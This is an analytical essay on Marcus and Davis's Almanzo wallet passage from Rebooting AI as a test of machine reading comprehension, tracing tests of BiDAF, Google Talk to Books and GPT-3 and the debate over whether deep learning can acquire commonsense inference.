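# Marcus and Davis's Almanzo Passage as a Test of Machine Reading

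## What is the Almanzo passage, and what did Marcus and Davis test with it?

The Almanzo passage is a short scene from Laura Ingalls Wilder's children's novel *Farmer Boy* (1933), in which a boy named Almanzo returns a lost wallet to its owner. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, both of New York University, quoted it in *Rebooting AI* (2019), a popular book about artificial intelligence, and asked five questions about it that are easy for people. They wrote that no computer program of the time could answer such questions reliably, because the answers depend on commonsense inference, which means using everyday knowledge of people, objects and events to work out what a text leaves unsaid.

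Much of the book criticizes deep learning, the method behind most of the celebrated AI of the 2010s. Deep learning means training neural networks, which are made of many layers of simple, connected numerical units, on large amounts of data until their outputs fit the examples. The fourth chapter, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, applies this criticism to reading and uses the wallet scene as its main example. Marcus and Davis finished the text early in 2019, so they describe the machines of 2018 and early 2019.

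### The scene

The scene comes from chapter 28, "Mr. Thompson's Pocketbook" (a pocketbook being a wallet). Almanzo is riding to town on top of a load of hay when he spots a fat black wallet beside the road, just past a bridge. Nothing in it shows who owns it. His father counts fifteen hundred dollars and then reasons his way to the owner. Anyone who carries that much must be afraid of banks. The creases show that he has carried the bills for some time, and since they are large and folded together he probably got them all at once. So who is suspicious and stingy, and has sold something valuable lately? Thompson, who sold some land last fall. (This is a fine piece of commonsense inference in its own right. Marcus and Davis, who only needed a lead-in, just report that the father guesses.)

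In town, the father has to wait his turn in a store, so he sends Almanzo to look for Thompson. The boy finds him in a wagon-shop, arguing over a price. The quoted lines begin when Almanzo asks Thompson whether he has lost a pocketbook. Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it, and demands to know what the boy knows about it. "Is this it?" Almanzo asks. Thompson snatches the pocketbook, counts the bills twice, gives a long sigh of relief and says, "Well, this durn boy didn't steal any of it."

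Marcus and Davis's quotation differs slightly from one online transcription of the novel, possibly because the editions differ. In the transcription, Thompson "clapped" his hand to his pocket and says "yes" three times instead of twice. In their lead-in, the wallet is also lying in the street, but in the novel Almanzo found it on the way into town. These differences don't affect the questions.

Marcus and Davis mark one cut in the passage with an ellipsis. The missing words finish the sentence about counting the money and compare Thompson to a man skinning a flea for its hide and tallow. The comparison echoes a joke Almanzo's father made about Thompson earlier in the chapter, and it tells the reader what sort of man Thompson is. The quotation also ends before Thompson offers Almanzo a nickel, Almanzo hands it back, and the furious owner of the wagon-shop makes Thompson pay the boy two hundred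 dollars.

### The five questions

Here are the questions, each with the answer a person would give:

1. *Why did Mr. Thompson slap his pocket with his hand?* To feel whether his wallet was still there.
2. *Before Almanzo spoke, did Mr. Thompson realize that he had lost his wallet?* No.
3. *What is Almanzo referring to when he asks "Is this it?"* The wallet he has with him, which he thinks may be the one Thompson lost.
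4. *Who almost lost $1,500?* Mr. Thompson.
5. *Was all of the money still in the wallet?* Yes.

To get the first answer, a reader has to know that people keep wallets in their pockets and can feel them through the cloth, and Wilder saw no need to mention either fact. "No AI yet devised could reliably handle queries like these," Marcus and Davis wrote. Because they said "reliably," a program that got one right by luck would not have disproved the claim. They did not think the task was impossible for a machine. They argued that almost any newspaper article would work as well as this scene, and used an April 2017 article about Ella Fitzgerald's hundredth birthday to ask whether the singer was alive in 1860.

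### Machine reading in 2018

The claim went against news from early 2018, when Microsoft and Alibaba announced systems that matched human readers on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions about short paragraphs, and a program answers each one by picking out a stretch of words from the paragraph, a task called extractive question answering. In the original version, every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a program only had to find the words that looked most related to the question and never had to decide whether the text supported an answer.

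Marcus and Davis thought the Microsoft and Alibaba systems would fall far short of handling the wallet scene, though they don't report testing them on it. Andy Boyd was similarly doubtful in a University of Houston radio essay on reading programs. He found them useful for answering customers' simple questions and searching legal documents, but thought they comprehended nothing.

The chapter discusses Google Talk to Books in the most detail. The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented it at the 2018 TED conference as a new way to explore books. Google had indexed the sentences of 100,000 books and turned each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. When a user typed a question, the program found the twenty sentences whose vectors were most similar to the question's vector. Marcus and Davis asked it who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver. Six of the twenty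 results correctly named Judas, and nine concerned Micah the Ephraimite, a much more obscure figure from the Book of Judges. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", Judas appeared in a tenth of the results. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", Judas no longer appeared.

They repeated the queries on 2 August 2019 and published the results on a web page of updates to the book. One of the three wordings now brought up Judas three times, another once, and the third not at all. A separate question, about the seven Horcruxes in the Harry Potter stories, had previously produced no usable list but now produced two correct answers. Marcus and Davis attributed the improvement to new books that happened to contain such a list.

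The Judas queries are good evidence that Talk to Books relied on wording, but weaker evidence of how it would have handled the wallet scene, because it was a search tool. It searched a library for sentences and didn't answer questions about a passage it was given. Marcus and Davis only ask readers to imagine how badly it would have done on the Almanzo passage.

### The trials at the Allen Institute

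Marcus and Davis tested the Almanzo story on an Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence website where anyone could paste in a text and question a model about it. They asked four questions on 16 November 2018 and the same four again on 10 August 2019. They give the first results in a footnote to the chapter and the second on the updates page, and they record no other trials of the passage in either place.

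| Question | 16 November 2018 | 10 August 2019 | Result both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much money was in the pocketbook? | Correct (wording not given) | "Fifteen hundred dollars" | Right |
| What was in the pocketbook? | "counted the money" | "He opened it and hurriedly counted the money" | Incoherent |
| Who owns the pocketbook? | Correct (wording not given) | "Mr. Thompson" | Right |
| Who found the pocketbook? | "Mr. Thompson" | "Mr. Thompson" | Wrong (Almanzo) |

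The passage all but states the answers to the first three of these questions, which are simpler than the book's five. Marcus and Davis don't report testing this program or any other on those five. Because the footnote is attached to the sentence about what no AI could do, readers could easily think that a machine had tried the book's questions and failed. Their evidence was a program that did poorly on easier questions, and they argued that the harder ones were out of reach. That conclusion is quite reasonable as a guess about this particular program, since a system that cannot work out who found the wallet is unlikely to explain the slap.

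Marcus and Davis describe the program they tested only as the leading model then available on the site. In 2018 it was very probably BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow). *AllenNLP* (Gardner, Grus and colleagues, 2018) presented the institute's software library and online demos, and BiDAF was the library's model for reading comprehension. It was still the only reading-comprehension model on a later list, AllenNLP's *Models*, which also includes a model dated September 2018. The evidence for August 2019 is thinner. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) used BiDAF for reading comprehension in demos released that autumn, but by then AllenNLP supported three other reading models too, and one of those may have answered the second time.

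BiDAF could only answer a question by copying a stretch of the passage. According to the project page, AllenNLP's *BiDAF*, the network first encodes each word of the passage as numbers and runs them through layers that take account of the neighbouring words. It then uses a technique called attention to mix information from the question into each word of the passage. Finally, it gives every word one probability that the answer starts there and another that it stops there, and uses these to choose the stretch it outputs. The library's documentation, AllenNLP's *bidaf*, states that the question therefore "must be answerable by a span in the paragraph".

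Every answer whose wording Marcus and Davis recorded is a string of consecutive words from the scene. This explains the odd answer "counted the money" to the question of what was in the wallet. That answer is still wrong, since the system could have copied "Fifteen hundred dollars" instead.

The answer to the book's first question is that Thompson slapped his pocket to find out whether his wallet was in it, but no part of the passage states that. A program that can only copy from the passage might return "Did you lose a pocketbook?", which is what prompted the slap, but it cannot give Thompson's reason, whatever it has inferred about him. It cannot answer the second question either, because the answer is "no" and that word never occurs in the quoted lines. It could answer the third and fourth by copying "a pocketbook" and "Mr. Thompson", and the fifth because Thompson happens to shout "Yes".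 If Marcus and Davis had run all five questions, at least two failures would have been certain in advance, and those two would not have shown whether deep learning can make the inference.

BiDAF was not the best program of its day, either. It had led the field on SQuAD in early 2017, according to Gardner and colleagues, about a year before the Microsoft and Alibaba announcements. The version on the institute's list chose exactly the right words for 68.3 percent of the SQuAD questions used to test it.

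The quoted lines don't state who found the wallet. Almanzo asks about a pocketbook and then produces one, so a reader will gather that he found it, though the lines are also consistent with his father having picked it up. In the summary printed above the quotation, Marcus and Davis do say that Almanzo finds the wallet, but it is unclear whether they gave the program that summary too. In the footnote, they say only that they "entered the Almanzo story", and the updates page is no more exact. If they included the summary, the program missed something stated almost outright in its input. If they didn't, it failed at a small inference, which is a more forgivable error and closer to what the chapter is about. Either way, the program could have copied the name "Almanzo" from the text.

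BiDAF and programs like it could only copy their answers from the passage, but deep learning in general does not have this limit. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. In *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?*, Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss (2021) describe how such a model answers questions. The user supplies the passage, the question, and then a cue that an answer should follow, and the model continues the text with likely next words. Those words need not appear in the passage, so a language model can at least attempt the question about the slap.

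### Older tests with short stories

The story that Summers-Stay and colleagues used was much older than *Rebooting AI*. Researchers had been trying to get computers to understand little stories since the 1970s, and Marcus and Davis mention some of that work, above all Roger Schank's at Yale. Schank proposed using scripts, which are stored outlines of how familiar kinds of events normally go. In a restaurant, the customer sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. A program with that script, told that a man ordered a steak and later left, can infer that he probably ate it. But somebody had to write the scripts, and when Schank's group had a program called SAM working by 1975, it had only one. Marcus and Davis add that most stories require many kinds of knowledge that do not come in scripts. Collecting all that knowledge was daunting, and researchers eventually moved on to easier problems such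 as web search.

The closest precedent for the Almanzo passage is a 1976 memo by the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy. In it, he called a *New York Times* report of a robbery in Brooklyn "my candidate for a target for a natural language understander". The robbers had taken $1,200 but wanted more. They pushed a furniture salesman, John J. Hug, down a freight elevator shaft, and one of them tried to crush him with the elevator car. Buffer springs at the bottom stopped the car about twelve inches above him.

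McCarthy then listed questions that an intelligent person or program should be able to answer, and answered most of them himself. Summers-Stay and colleagues, who put the questions to the language model GPT-3 decades later, counted 25. One asks where Mr. Hug lives, which McCarthy noted needs only a literal understanding of one sentence. Many of the others are much more like the questions about Thompson. For example, they ask whether Mr. Hug wanted to be crushed (no), who had the money at the end (the robbers), and what would have happened if there had been no buffer springs. McCarthy also asked for the robbers' names and addresses. The right response is that the report does not give them, but a program like BiDAF could not have said so because it always copies something from the text.

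McCarthy was interested in why such answers are not simply in the text. A reader of the report will say that only Mr. Hug and the robbers were in the store during the attack, yet one could add a bystander without contradicting any sentence of the story. McCarthy proposed that a program should translate the report into formal logic and then build what he called its minimal completion, a fuller set of statements that includes no more people or things than the story requires. Some of his questions have answers that follow from the completion but not from the report alone. He had no working program, and thought AI was "not very close" to genuinely understanding such stories. In 1996, he wrote in a note added to *An Example for Natural Language Understanding and the AI Problems it Raises* (1976) that its problems "haven't been solved or even substantially reformulated".

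## Why did they think deep learning could not read such a story?

Marcus and Davis thought that even the first question, why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket, takes far more reasoning than it seems to. In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* they go through it step by step. Before Almanzo speaks, Thompson assumes that his wallet is still in his pocket. Almanzo's question makes him realize that he might have lost it, so he slaps the pocket to find out. When he doesn't feel the wallet where he usually keeps it, he concludes that he has lost it.

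Wilder describes only the jump, the slap and the shout, and the reader has to infer the rest. The first inference is that Thompson did not already know his wallet was gone, which also answers the book's second question. A reader probably works this out partly by reasoning back from the slap, since a man who knew his wallet was gone would have no reason to feel for it.

Marcus and Davis list five pieces of knowledge that a reader probably uses here without noticing:

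- People can drop things without realizing it. This concerns how events relate to people's states of mind.
- People often carry their wallets in their pockets. This concerns how people use objects.
- People often carry money in their wallets, and money matters to them because they can pay for things with it. This concerns customs and economics.
- People who have assumed that something important is true, and then learn that it might not be, often check urgently. This concerns psychology.
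- You can often tell whether something is in your pocket by feeling the outside of it. This combines knowledge of how hands, pockets and wallets interact with knowledge of the senses.

All five are general facts that a child knows, and none is about Thompson. The hard part is picking these five out of everything a reader knows and fitting them together.

Answering the third question, about what Almanzo means by "Is this it?", also takes some knowledge of language. "This" is the wallet Almanzo is holding, and "it" is the wallet Thompson has lost. Almanzo asks because he doesn't yet know they are the same wallet. A reader therefore has to keep the two descriptions separate until Thompson says "that's it!" and then apply both to one wallet.

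Marcus and Davis also imagine two changes to the story. In one, Almanzo says he has found his own grandmother's wallet, and we would no longer expect Thompson to react so urgently. A program that had only learned that people slap their pockets when somebody mentions a missing wallet would get this wrong, because the reaction depends on whose wallet it is. In the other, a robber has taken Thompson's wallet at knifepoint. The wallet is still missing, but we would be surprised if Thompson didn't know, so the answer to the second question changes from no to yes. People can lose things without noticing, but a reader has to know when this applies.

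The article on Ella Fitzgerald's hundredth birthday shows that the same problems arise outside children's fiction. To work out that she was alive in 1960 but not in 1860, a reader needs to do some subtraction and know that people are alive only from birth to death. Marcus and Davis also ask whether a saxophonist who had played alongside her thought she was an alcoholic beverage when he compared her to a vintage bottle of wine.

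### The argument

Marcus and Davis state flatly that deep learning will not solve this problem. They give their reasons over several pages, and the argument comes down to four premises:

1. Deep learning learns correlations, such as those between images and labels.
2. It has no direct way of handling compositionality, which is the way a sentence's meaning is built from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement.
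3. It has no good way of bringing in background knowledge, and almost every sentence requires some.
4. It turns an input into a label, whereas a reader builds a cognitive model, an inner representation of the story's people, objects and events and how they are related.

Marcus and Davis illustrate compositionality with the sentence "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth". Two of its phrases refer to heavenly bodies, another refers to a length, and the grammar combines them into a claim about distance. They thought deep learning had only separate features with no such structure. As evidence, in August 2018 they gave Google Translate a sentence about an electrician "whom we called to fix the telephone" and who "works on Sundays". The French translation used *fonctionne*, the verb for a machine that works, as if the telephone were the subject. By March 2019 the program translated the sentence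 correctly, but the mistake came back if they left off the final period or changed the electrician to an engineer. These errors are good evidence that the program had no reliable grasp of the grammar, but weaker evidence that no network could acquire one.

Marcus and Davis based their premise about background knowledge on a contrast with labelling pictures. In that task, how the program arrives at the right label doesn't matter, and little other knowledge is involved. The five facts behind Thompson's slap come from all over a reader's knowledge, and Marcus and Davis saw no way for a deep learning system to store such facts or reason with them.

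The idea of a cognitive model comes from psychology. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, a long paper that restates and extends the book's position, explains what one has to contain: some entities, their properties, and information about time, including what each character knew when. For the wallet scene, part of it might look like this:

| Moment | Where the wallet is | What Thompson believes |
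|---|---|---|
| Before Almanzo speaks | With Almanzo | It is in his pocket |
| After "Did you lose a pocketbook?" | With Almanzo | It may be missing |
| After the slap | With Almanzo | He has lost it |
| After "Is this it?" | In Almanzo's hand | Almanzo has it, perhaps without all the money |
| After the counting | In Thompson's hands | He has it back with all the money |

A reader can take several of the book's answers directly from such a table, and can also change an entry and work out what follows. For example, if Thompson had felt for his wallet and found a bulge where he expected it, he would have gone back to believing that it was in his pocket, and would presumably have told Almanzo that he hadn't lost anything. He would have been wrong, because Almanzo had the wallet.

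Marcus and Davis make their strongest claim about this case, writing that you cannot ask a deep learning system what would have happened if Thompson had found a bulge, because "it's not even part of the paradigm." The claim holds for a translation program, which would just translate the question, and for a program that labels photographs, but not for a language model, which accepts any text. According to Marcus, GPT-2, the OpenAI language model that drew wide attention in 2019, came out after the book went to press. He was soon typing questions into it himself. He could then complain that its answers were bad, which is a weaker objection than saying the question cannot be asked.

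### Three different claims

The chapter runs together three claims that need different support:

- Current systems: no program of early 2019 can reliably answer questions like the five.
- Deep learning: no program that relies on deep learning alone ever will.
- Cognitive models: nothing can read a story without building an explicit model of what happens in it.

The programs' failures support the claim about current systems well enough that it hardly needs the four premises. These failures include the searches for Judas, the electrician, and the Allen Institute program's wrong answer about who found the wallet. The premises are useful for explaining why such different programs failed in similar ways.

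The claim about deep learning depends on these premises, above all those about compositionality and background knowledge. Marcus and Davis write that deep learning has no *direct* way of handling the first and no *good* way of handling the second. Both phrases describe what engineers had built into the networks. A network might still learn an indirect way of doing these things in training. To rule that out, one has to assume that training will not give networks any ability their designers did not build in.

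Marcus and Davis come closest to stating this assumption in their footnote on the electrician, where they write that the same general problems are likely to recur so long as "the basic nature of the algorithm remains the same". That was a reasonable prediction in 2019, but it extrapolates from the programs of the day, and they don't explain what would count as a change in the algorithm's basic nature. GPT-2, for example, used a newer network design called the Transformer. Transformers could prove the prediction wrong only if their design wasn't a basic change. Marcus evidently thought it wasn't, because in 2020 he made the same criticisms of Transformers.

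The premise that deep learning maps inputs to labels supports the claim less than it seems to. In a sense, a language model also maps an input to a label, which is the next word. By doing this repeatedly, it can produce an answer of any length to any question, so the restriction to labels doesn't limit what it can be used for.

Marcus and Davis base their claim about cognitive models on how people read, and they assume that a machine would have to do something similar. Elsewhere in the book, they write that "there can be no reading without rich cognitive models". If that is right, and if deep learning cannot build such models, then deep learning cannot read. But a network might keep track of who has the wallet among its millions of numbers, in a form that nobody designed. It would then have a cognitive model of some kind, and the claim that deep learning cannot build one would be false, even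 if reading does require one. The model might still not be explicit. Marcus uses that word in 2020 to mean directly represented and readily shared, and a pattern in a network's numbers might be neither.

### Would more data help?

Marcus and Davis doubted that bigger networks and more text would fix these failures, as many researchers hoped. Deep learning had worked well for translation, they argued, because the Canadian parliament and others publish the same proceedings in French and English, and a program can learn from the matching sentences. Nobody has a collection of questions and answers of that size. Even if somebody made one, it would be a tiny sample of the questions people can ask, and deep learning does worse the further a question is from its training examples. "In a truly open-ended world, there will never be enough data," they write elsewhere in the book. They feared that the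 field would keep patching failures one at a time with more data indefinitely.

One part of this argument depends on a program learning to answer questions from examples of questions and answers. A language model learns from ordinary text, which is vastly more plentiful. The other part, that programs have trouble with material unlike their training examples, also applies to language models.

Marcus had been making that second point since 1998, and *The Next Decade in AI* explains it with a small example. A simple network called a multilayer perceptron is trained to copy binary numbers, so that 0010 gives 0010 and 1010 gives 1010. The training set contains only even numbers, which in binary always end in 0. The network then copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it typically returns 1110. A person sees that the output always matches the input and applies this to the last digit too,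 but the network has only seen a 0 in that position, so it keeps producing 0. Marcus reported that neither adding more layers between input and output nor making those layers larger helped.

This clearly shows that a network can fit all its training examples and still miss the rule behind them. But Marcus limits the point to certain kinds of networks, and how well a network does depends on how its designer sets up the problem. Extending the point from four-digit numbers to stories requires evidence about networks that handle language.

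In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, Marcus tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. He gave it the beginning of a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, and GPT-2 continued that the total was five. In another test, somebody had left clothes at the dry cleaners and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2 placed them "at my mom's house". Both answers were of the right kind, a number and a place, but both were wrong. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 kept no record of individual things and what happens to them. A reader needs such a record to follow the wallet from Almanzo's hand to Thompson's.

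While Marcus was editing *The Next Decade in AI*, Google announced Meena, a chatbot trained on 341 gigabytes of text, almost ten times as much as GPT-2. Marcus called its best dialogues stunning, but in one of them it named Avenged Sevenfold as both its favorite and its least favorite band. "More data alone is probably not going to solve this," he wrote. Soon afterwards he dropped the "probably" and compared waiting for cognitive models to emerge from ever larger collections of text to waiting for a miracle. The evidence supports the cautious version better, because one contradictory conversation shows that the extra data had not removed the problem but doesn't show whether the problem was shrinking.

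Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, held nearly the opposite view. He told *The New Yorker* that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding." Marcus replied in The Gradient that prediction is only one component of comprehension. We often understand words we did not predict. Shakespeare's audience, for example, understood him when he compared someone to a summer's day, though they had not predicted the comparison.

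Marcus's reply doesn't refute Sutskever's claim, because it shows that perfect prediction isn't necessary for understanding, whereas Sutskever claimed that it would be enough. Knowing why Thompson slapped his pocket does help to predict how a sentence beginning "Thompson slapped his pocket because" will continue. But no real system predicts perfectly, so we can infer little from Sutskever's claim about what GPT-2 understood.

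### What they wanted instead

Marcus and Davis thought that machines could eventually read, and they did not want to go back to the AI of the 1970s. Classical AI, which uses hand-written rules and symbols, had also failed at reading. One of its standard tools, the template "PLACE1 is DISTANCE from PLACE2", can handle a sentence that gives the moon's distance in that form, but it fails when somebody writes that the moon "lies roughly 240,000 miles away from the earth". They thought that classical AI was good at compositionality and useful for building cognitive models but mediocre at learning, that deep learning was the reverse, and that both lacked common sense.

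Marcus and Davis therefore wanted a system that combined deep learning with symbol manipulation, which means operations on variables, as in algebra. Marcus's proposal had three other parts: a large store of general and causal knowledge (some of it built in from the start), methods for reasoning with that knowledge, and cognitive models. The rule "output equals *x*" shows how variables help, because it works for every *x*, including numbers that end in 1. A rule for the wallet scene might be that a person who learns that a valued possession may be missing will check where they keep it. This rule applies to any person and any possession, and it correctly predicts no urgent check when the wallet belongs to Almanzo's grandmother.

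Marcus's best example of such reasoning was CYC, a project that Doug Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic. Once people had translated the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* into logic by hand, CYC could draw subtle conclusions about what the characters knew and expected at each point. Marcus acknowledged that CYC had depended on this translation, and that most people who knew of the project thought it a failure after thousands of person-years of work. So in 2020 his proposal still lacked a way to get from ordinary sentences to a cognitive model, which is what a system would most need to read the Almanzo passage. He considered this an unsolved problem that very few people were working on.

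### Objections at the time

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, agreed with much of the diagnosis. He wrote in 2019 that current methods seemed weak when they had to generalize beyond their training data. When he debated Marcus in Montreal that December, the two found common ground on hybrid systems and differed over terminology and history, according to AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020). But Bengio expected the remedy to come from within deep learning. At a conference the same month, he described a new generation of neural networks that would handle compositionality and causal structure, according to JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine. After the debate, he bet that variants of deep learning could achieve the symbol-like computation that people may perform, but in a quite different way from classical AI.

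This objection challenges the assumption behind the claim about deep learning, because one can agree that existing networks handle compositionality badly and still expect later ones to do it well. Marcus answered that a network that succeeded might turn out to be manipulating symbols, even if its designers never intended it to, and that one would have to look inside to find out. If its parts did correspond to variables and operations, he would count that as a victory for symbols as well as for neural networks. This is a fair point about how to explain a success, but it concedes that training a network might produce the needed machinery without anyone building it in.

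Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), raised a different objection to the proposal. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, were closed tasks, whereas common sense is open-ended. The distinction is real, and it means that Sutton's history doesn't settle the question, but it isn't a reason to think the pattern will stop at common sense.

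In Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus recalls that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, called his 2018 defense of hybrid systems "mostly wrong", and that Geoffrey Hinton likened work on symbols to wasting time on gasoline engines when electric ones were plainly better. Marcus complained that Hinton had written nothing lengthy in recent years to explain this view. LeCun explained one of GPT-2's failures by saying that nobody had specifically trained it on numbers. Marcus responded with similar failures involving animals, objects and places.

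In a 2020 debate in MIT Technology Review, Danny Lange argued that a network with enough data and the right architecture can learn abstractions that people cannot interpret. Marcus answered that symbols are obviously useful, since almost all the world's software is built on them, but this could be true even if Lange was right.

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described such failures as part of a cycle in which a critic, usually Marcus, shows that a new model fails at some simple task and concludes that the task needs real intelligence. Then a bigger model of the same kind does the task, and the critic finds a harder one. Alexander's follow-up, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), quotes Marcus's response. Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to its successor GPT-3, but saw no reason to think that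 the underlying problem had gone away.

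## How have language models done on such passages since 2019?

Nobody seems to have published results for the five Almanzo questions on GPT-3 or any later language model. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists his tests of AI systems up to July 2025, and none of the titles mentions the story. The evidence has to come from similar tests, most of which used models that are now obsolete, so their scores only record how earlier models did.

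### The robbery questions

Summers-Stay and colleagues came closest in 2021, when they put McCarthy's 25 questions about the Brooklyn robbery to GPT-3. Each prompt (the text a model is given to continue) consisted of the whole newspaper report, then "Q." and one question, then "A." on a new line. They submitted each question separately, so the prompt never included the model's earlier answers. They also set the model to always pick the most likely next piece of text, which makes the results easier to repeat.

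GPT-3 came in several sizes. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the three smaller ones, but indirect evidence suggested that Ada had about 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), Babbage 1.3 billion and Curie 6.7 billion. Davinci, the largest, had 175 billion. Two more versions, with "instruct" in their names, had extra training on examples of question answering. The researchers tried all six with no instruction, with an instruction to answer from the passage, and with a further instruction to say so if the passage didn't contain enough information. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 25:

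| Version of GPT-3 | No instruction | Told to answer from the passage | Also told to say if information is lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-instruct-beta | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| Curie-instruct-beta | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Davinci | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Curie | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Babbage | 15 | 18 | 17 |
| Ada | 12 | 12 | 13 |

The top score of 21 is somewhat generous. The model clearly got four questions wrong, and the researchers thought perhaps five more of its answers were arguable, so a strict marker might have given it 16.

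Davinci was more than a hundred times as large as Babbage but did no better, apart from one extra point with the longest instruction. This gives some support to Marcus and Davis's doubts about bigger networks. The extra training on questions and answers seems to have helped more, although they had argued that no collection of questions and answers could be large enough. With only 25 questions and rough marking, though, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance.

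The researchers then wrote more questions for the best version, Davinci-instruct-beta, including some about things a writer leaves out because readers already know them. One researcher had argued that a program could never learn such things from text alone, because they aren't in the text. GPT-3 often got these questions right anyway. It correctly answered that "a third" in the report meant the third robber, and that a car that "stopped 12 inches above him" had stopped moving. But the wording of a question could lead it to a wrong answer. After being told that a shoe store sells shoes and a book store sells books, it answered that a downtown Brooklyn store sells "Brooklyn".

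GPT-3 also did reasonably well on what characters think and feel. Asked why Mr. Hug gave the robbers $1,200, it answered that he was afraid they would kill him. The report mentions no such fear, so the answer takes much the same kind of inference as explaining why Thompson slapped his pocket. The researchers added short stories from a psychological test of whether people can work out what others are thinking. In one, a boy named James meets his friend's enormous dog and tells her that she has an elephant, not a dog. GPT-3 answered that this wasn't true and that James had said it because he was surprised by the dog's size.

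GPT-3, a deep learning system, also gave sensible answers to many counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened had something been different. Asked about the salesman being Superman instead, it said he could have flown out of the shaft. Marcus and Davis had thought nobody could even put this kind of question to a deep learning system.

GPT-3 did much worse on counterfactual questions that required deduction or keeping track of time. Asked what would have happened if Mr. Hug had been on the second floor instead of the first, it wrongly answered that the car would have crushed him. It was also weak at arithmetic. Mr. Hug is 61 in the report, and when one question placed the events in 1975 and asked how old he would be in 2020, GPT-3 answered 91 instead of 106.

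### Unfinished stories

Marcus and Davis had tested GPT-3 a year earlier with help from Summers-Stay, who ran the prompts because OpenAI would not give them access. They gave the model the start of a very short story and judged how it continued, rather than asking questions about a finished one. In one story, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell anything because of a cold, and drink it, and GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead."

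In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests. They warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that used a version of GPT-3, and discarded every prompt it handled well. The tests also included some near-duplicates, because they had rerun prompts with minor typos. They firmly discouraged anyone from using the collection to measure progress.

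Marcus and Davis ran most prompts at two settings, one of which added some randomness to the choice of words. Comparing the two shows how unreliable GPT-3 was. One prompt says that your mother was in Barcelona and your father was in Tokyo when you were born, and leaves the model to say where you were born. The answer depends on the unstated fact that babies are born where their mothers are. GPT-3 wrote Barcelona at one setting and Tokyo at the other. Marcus and Davis had said in their book that no AI could answer their questions *reliably*, and this inconsistency is a good example of what they meant.

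In 2022 Scott Alexander retried some of the failures on a newer version of GPT-3. *My Bet* reports that the newer version got four and a half out of six prompts right, including half a point for one about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. For a table that was too wide for a doorway, it suggested taking off the legs, whereas the old version had suggested sawing the door in half. Of nine older prompts that GPT-2 had failed, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was.

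Alexander thought some of the remaining errors came from the prompts' wording. In one prompt, the narrator leaves some keys in a pub and goes home, and the text ends with "My keys are now". GPT-3 completed the sentence by placing them in the narrator's purse. People often write "now" in such a sentence when something has moved, so this continuation is fairly natural, even though it's wrong. When Alexander asked directly where the keys were, GPT-3 answered that they were on the table in the bar. The Almanzo questions are also direct, so a model's performance on unfinished sentences may understate how well it would answer them.

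Marcus and Davis replied by rerunning the whole collection of tests, with duplicates removed. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports that of 80 tests, 40 succeeded, 32 failed and 8 were flawed, which raised the success rate from 45 percent to 50 percent. They found that the new version gave fewer bizarre answers and made subtler mistakes, but that on strict marking it had improved only slightly. It also got some things wrong that the old version had got right. In one test, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3's answer for the number of frogs now on the log was seven in 2020, which is correct, but five in 2022. In another test, the new version's answer was that a child with a mother in Barcelona and a father in Tokyo had been born in an airplane.

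They also pointed out a flaw in Alexander's method. Because he retested only prompts that the earlier model had failed, he could find improvement but not deterioration. Their own comparison is better, but its totals are not fully comparable because the 2020 total combines two settings and the 2022 total comes from one. It also relies on a collection that they had told others not to use for this purpose.

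The small improvement of 2022 stopped being an argument against newer models in 2023, when a user gave GPT-4 all fifteen prompts from Alexander's post, with an instruction to keep each answer under about 50 words, and judged every answer correct. The objection about retesting failures applies here too, since a perfect score on fifteen old failures doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have failed at something GPT-3 could do. But these particular examples were no longer evidence of what language models cannot do.

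### The Winograd schemas

Davis was more closely involved in another test of common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 and developed with Davis and Leora Morgenstern. It uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about how objects fit into containers. The third Almanzo question, about "Is this it?", is similar to these puzzles but harder.

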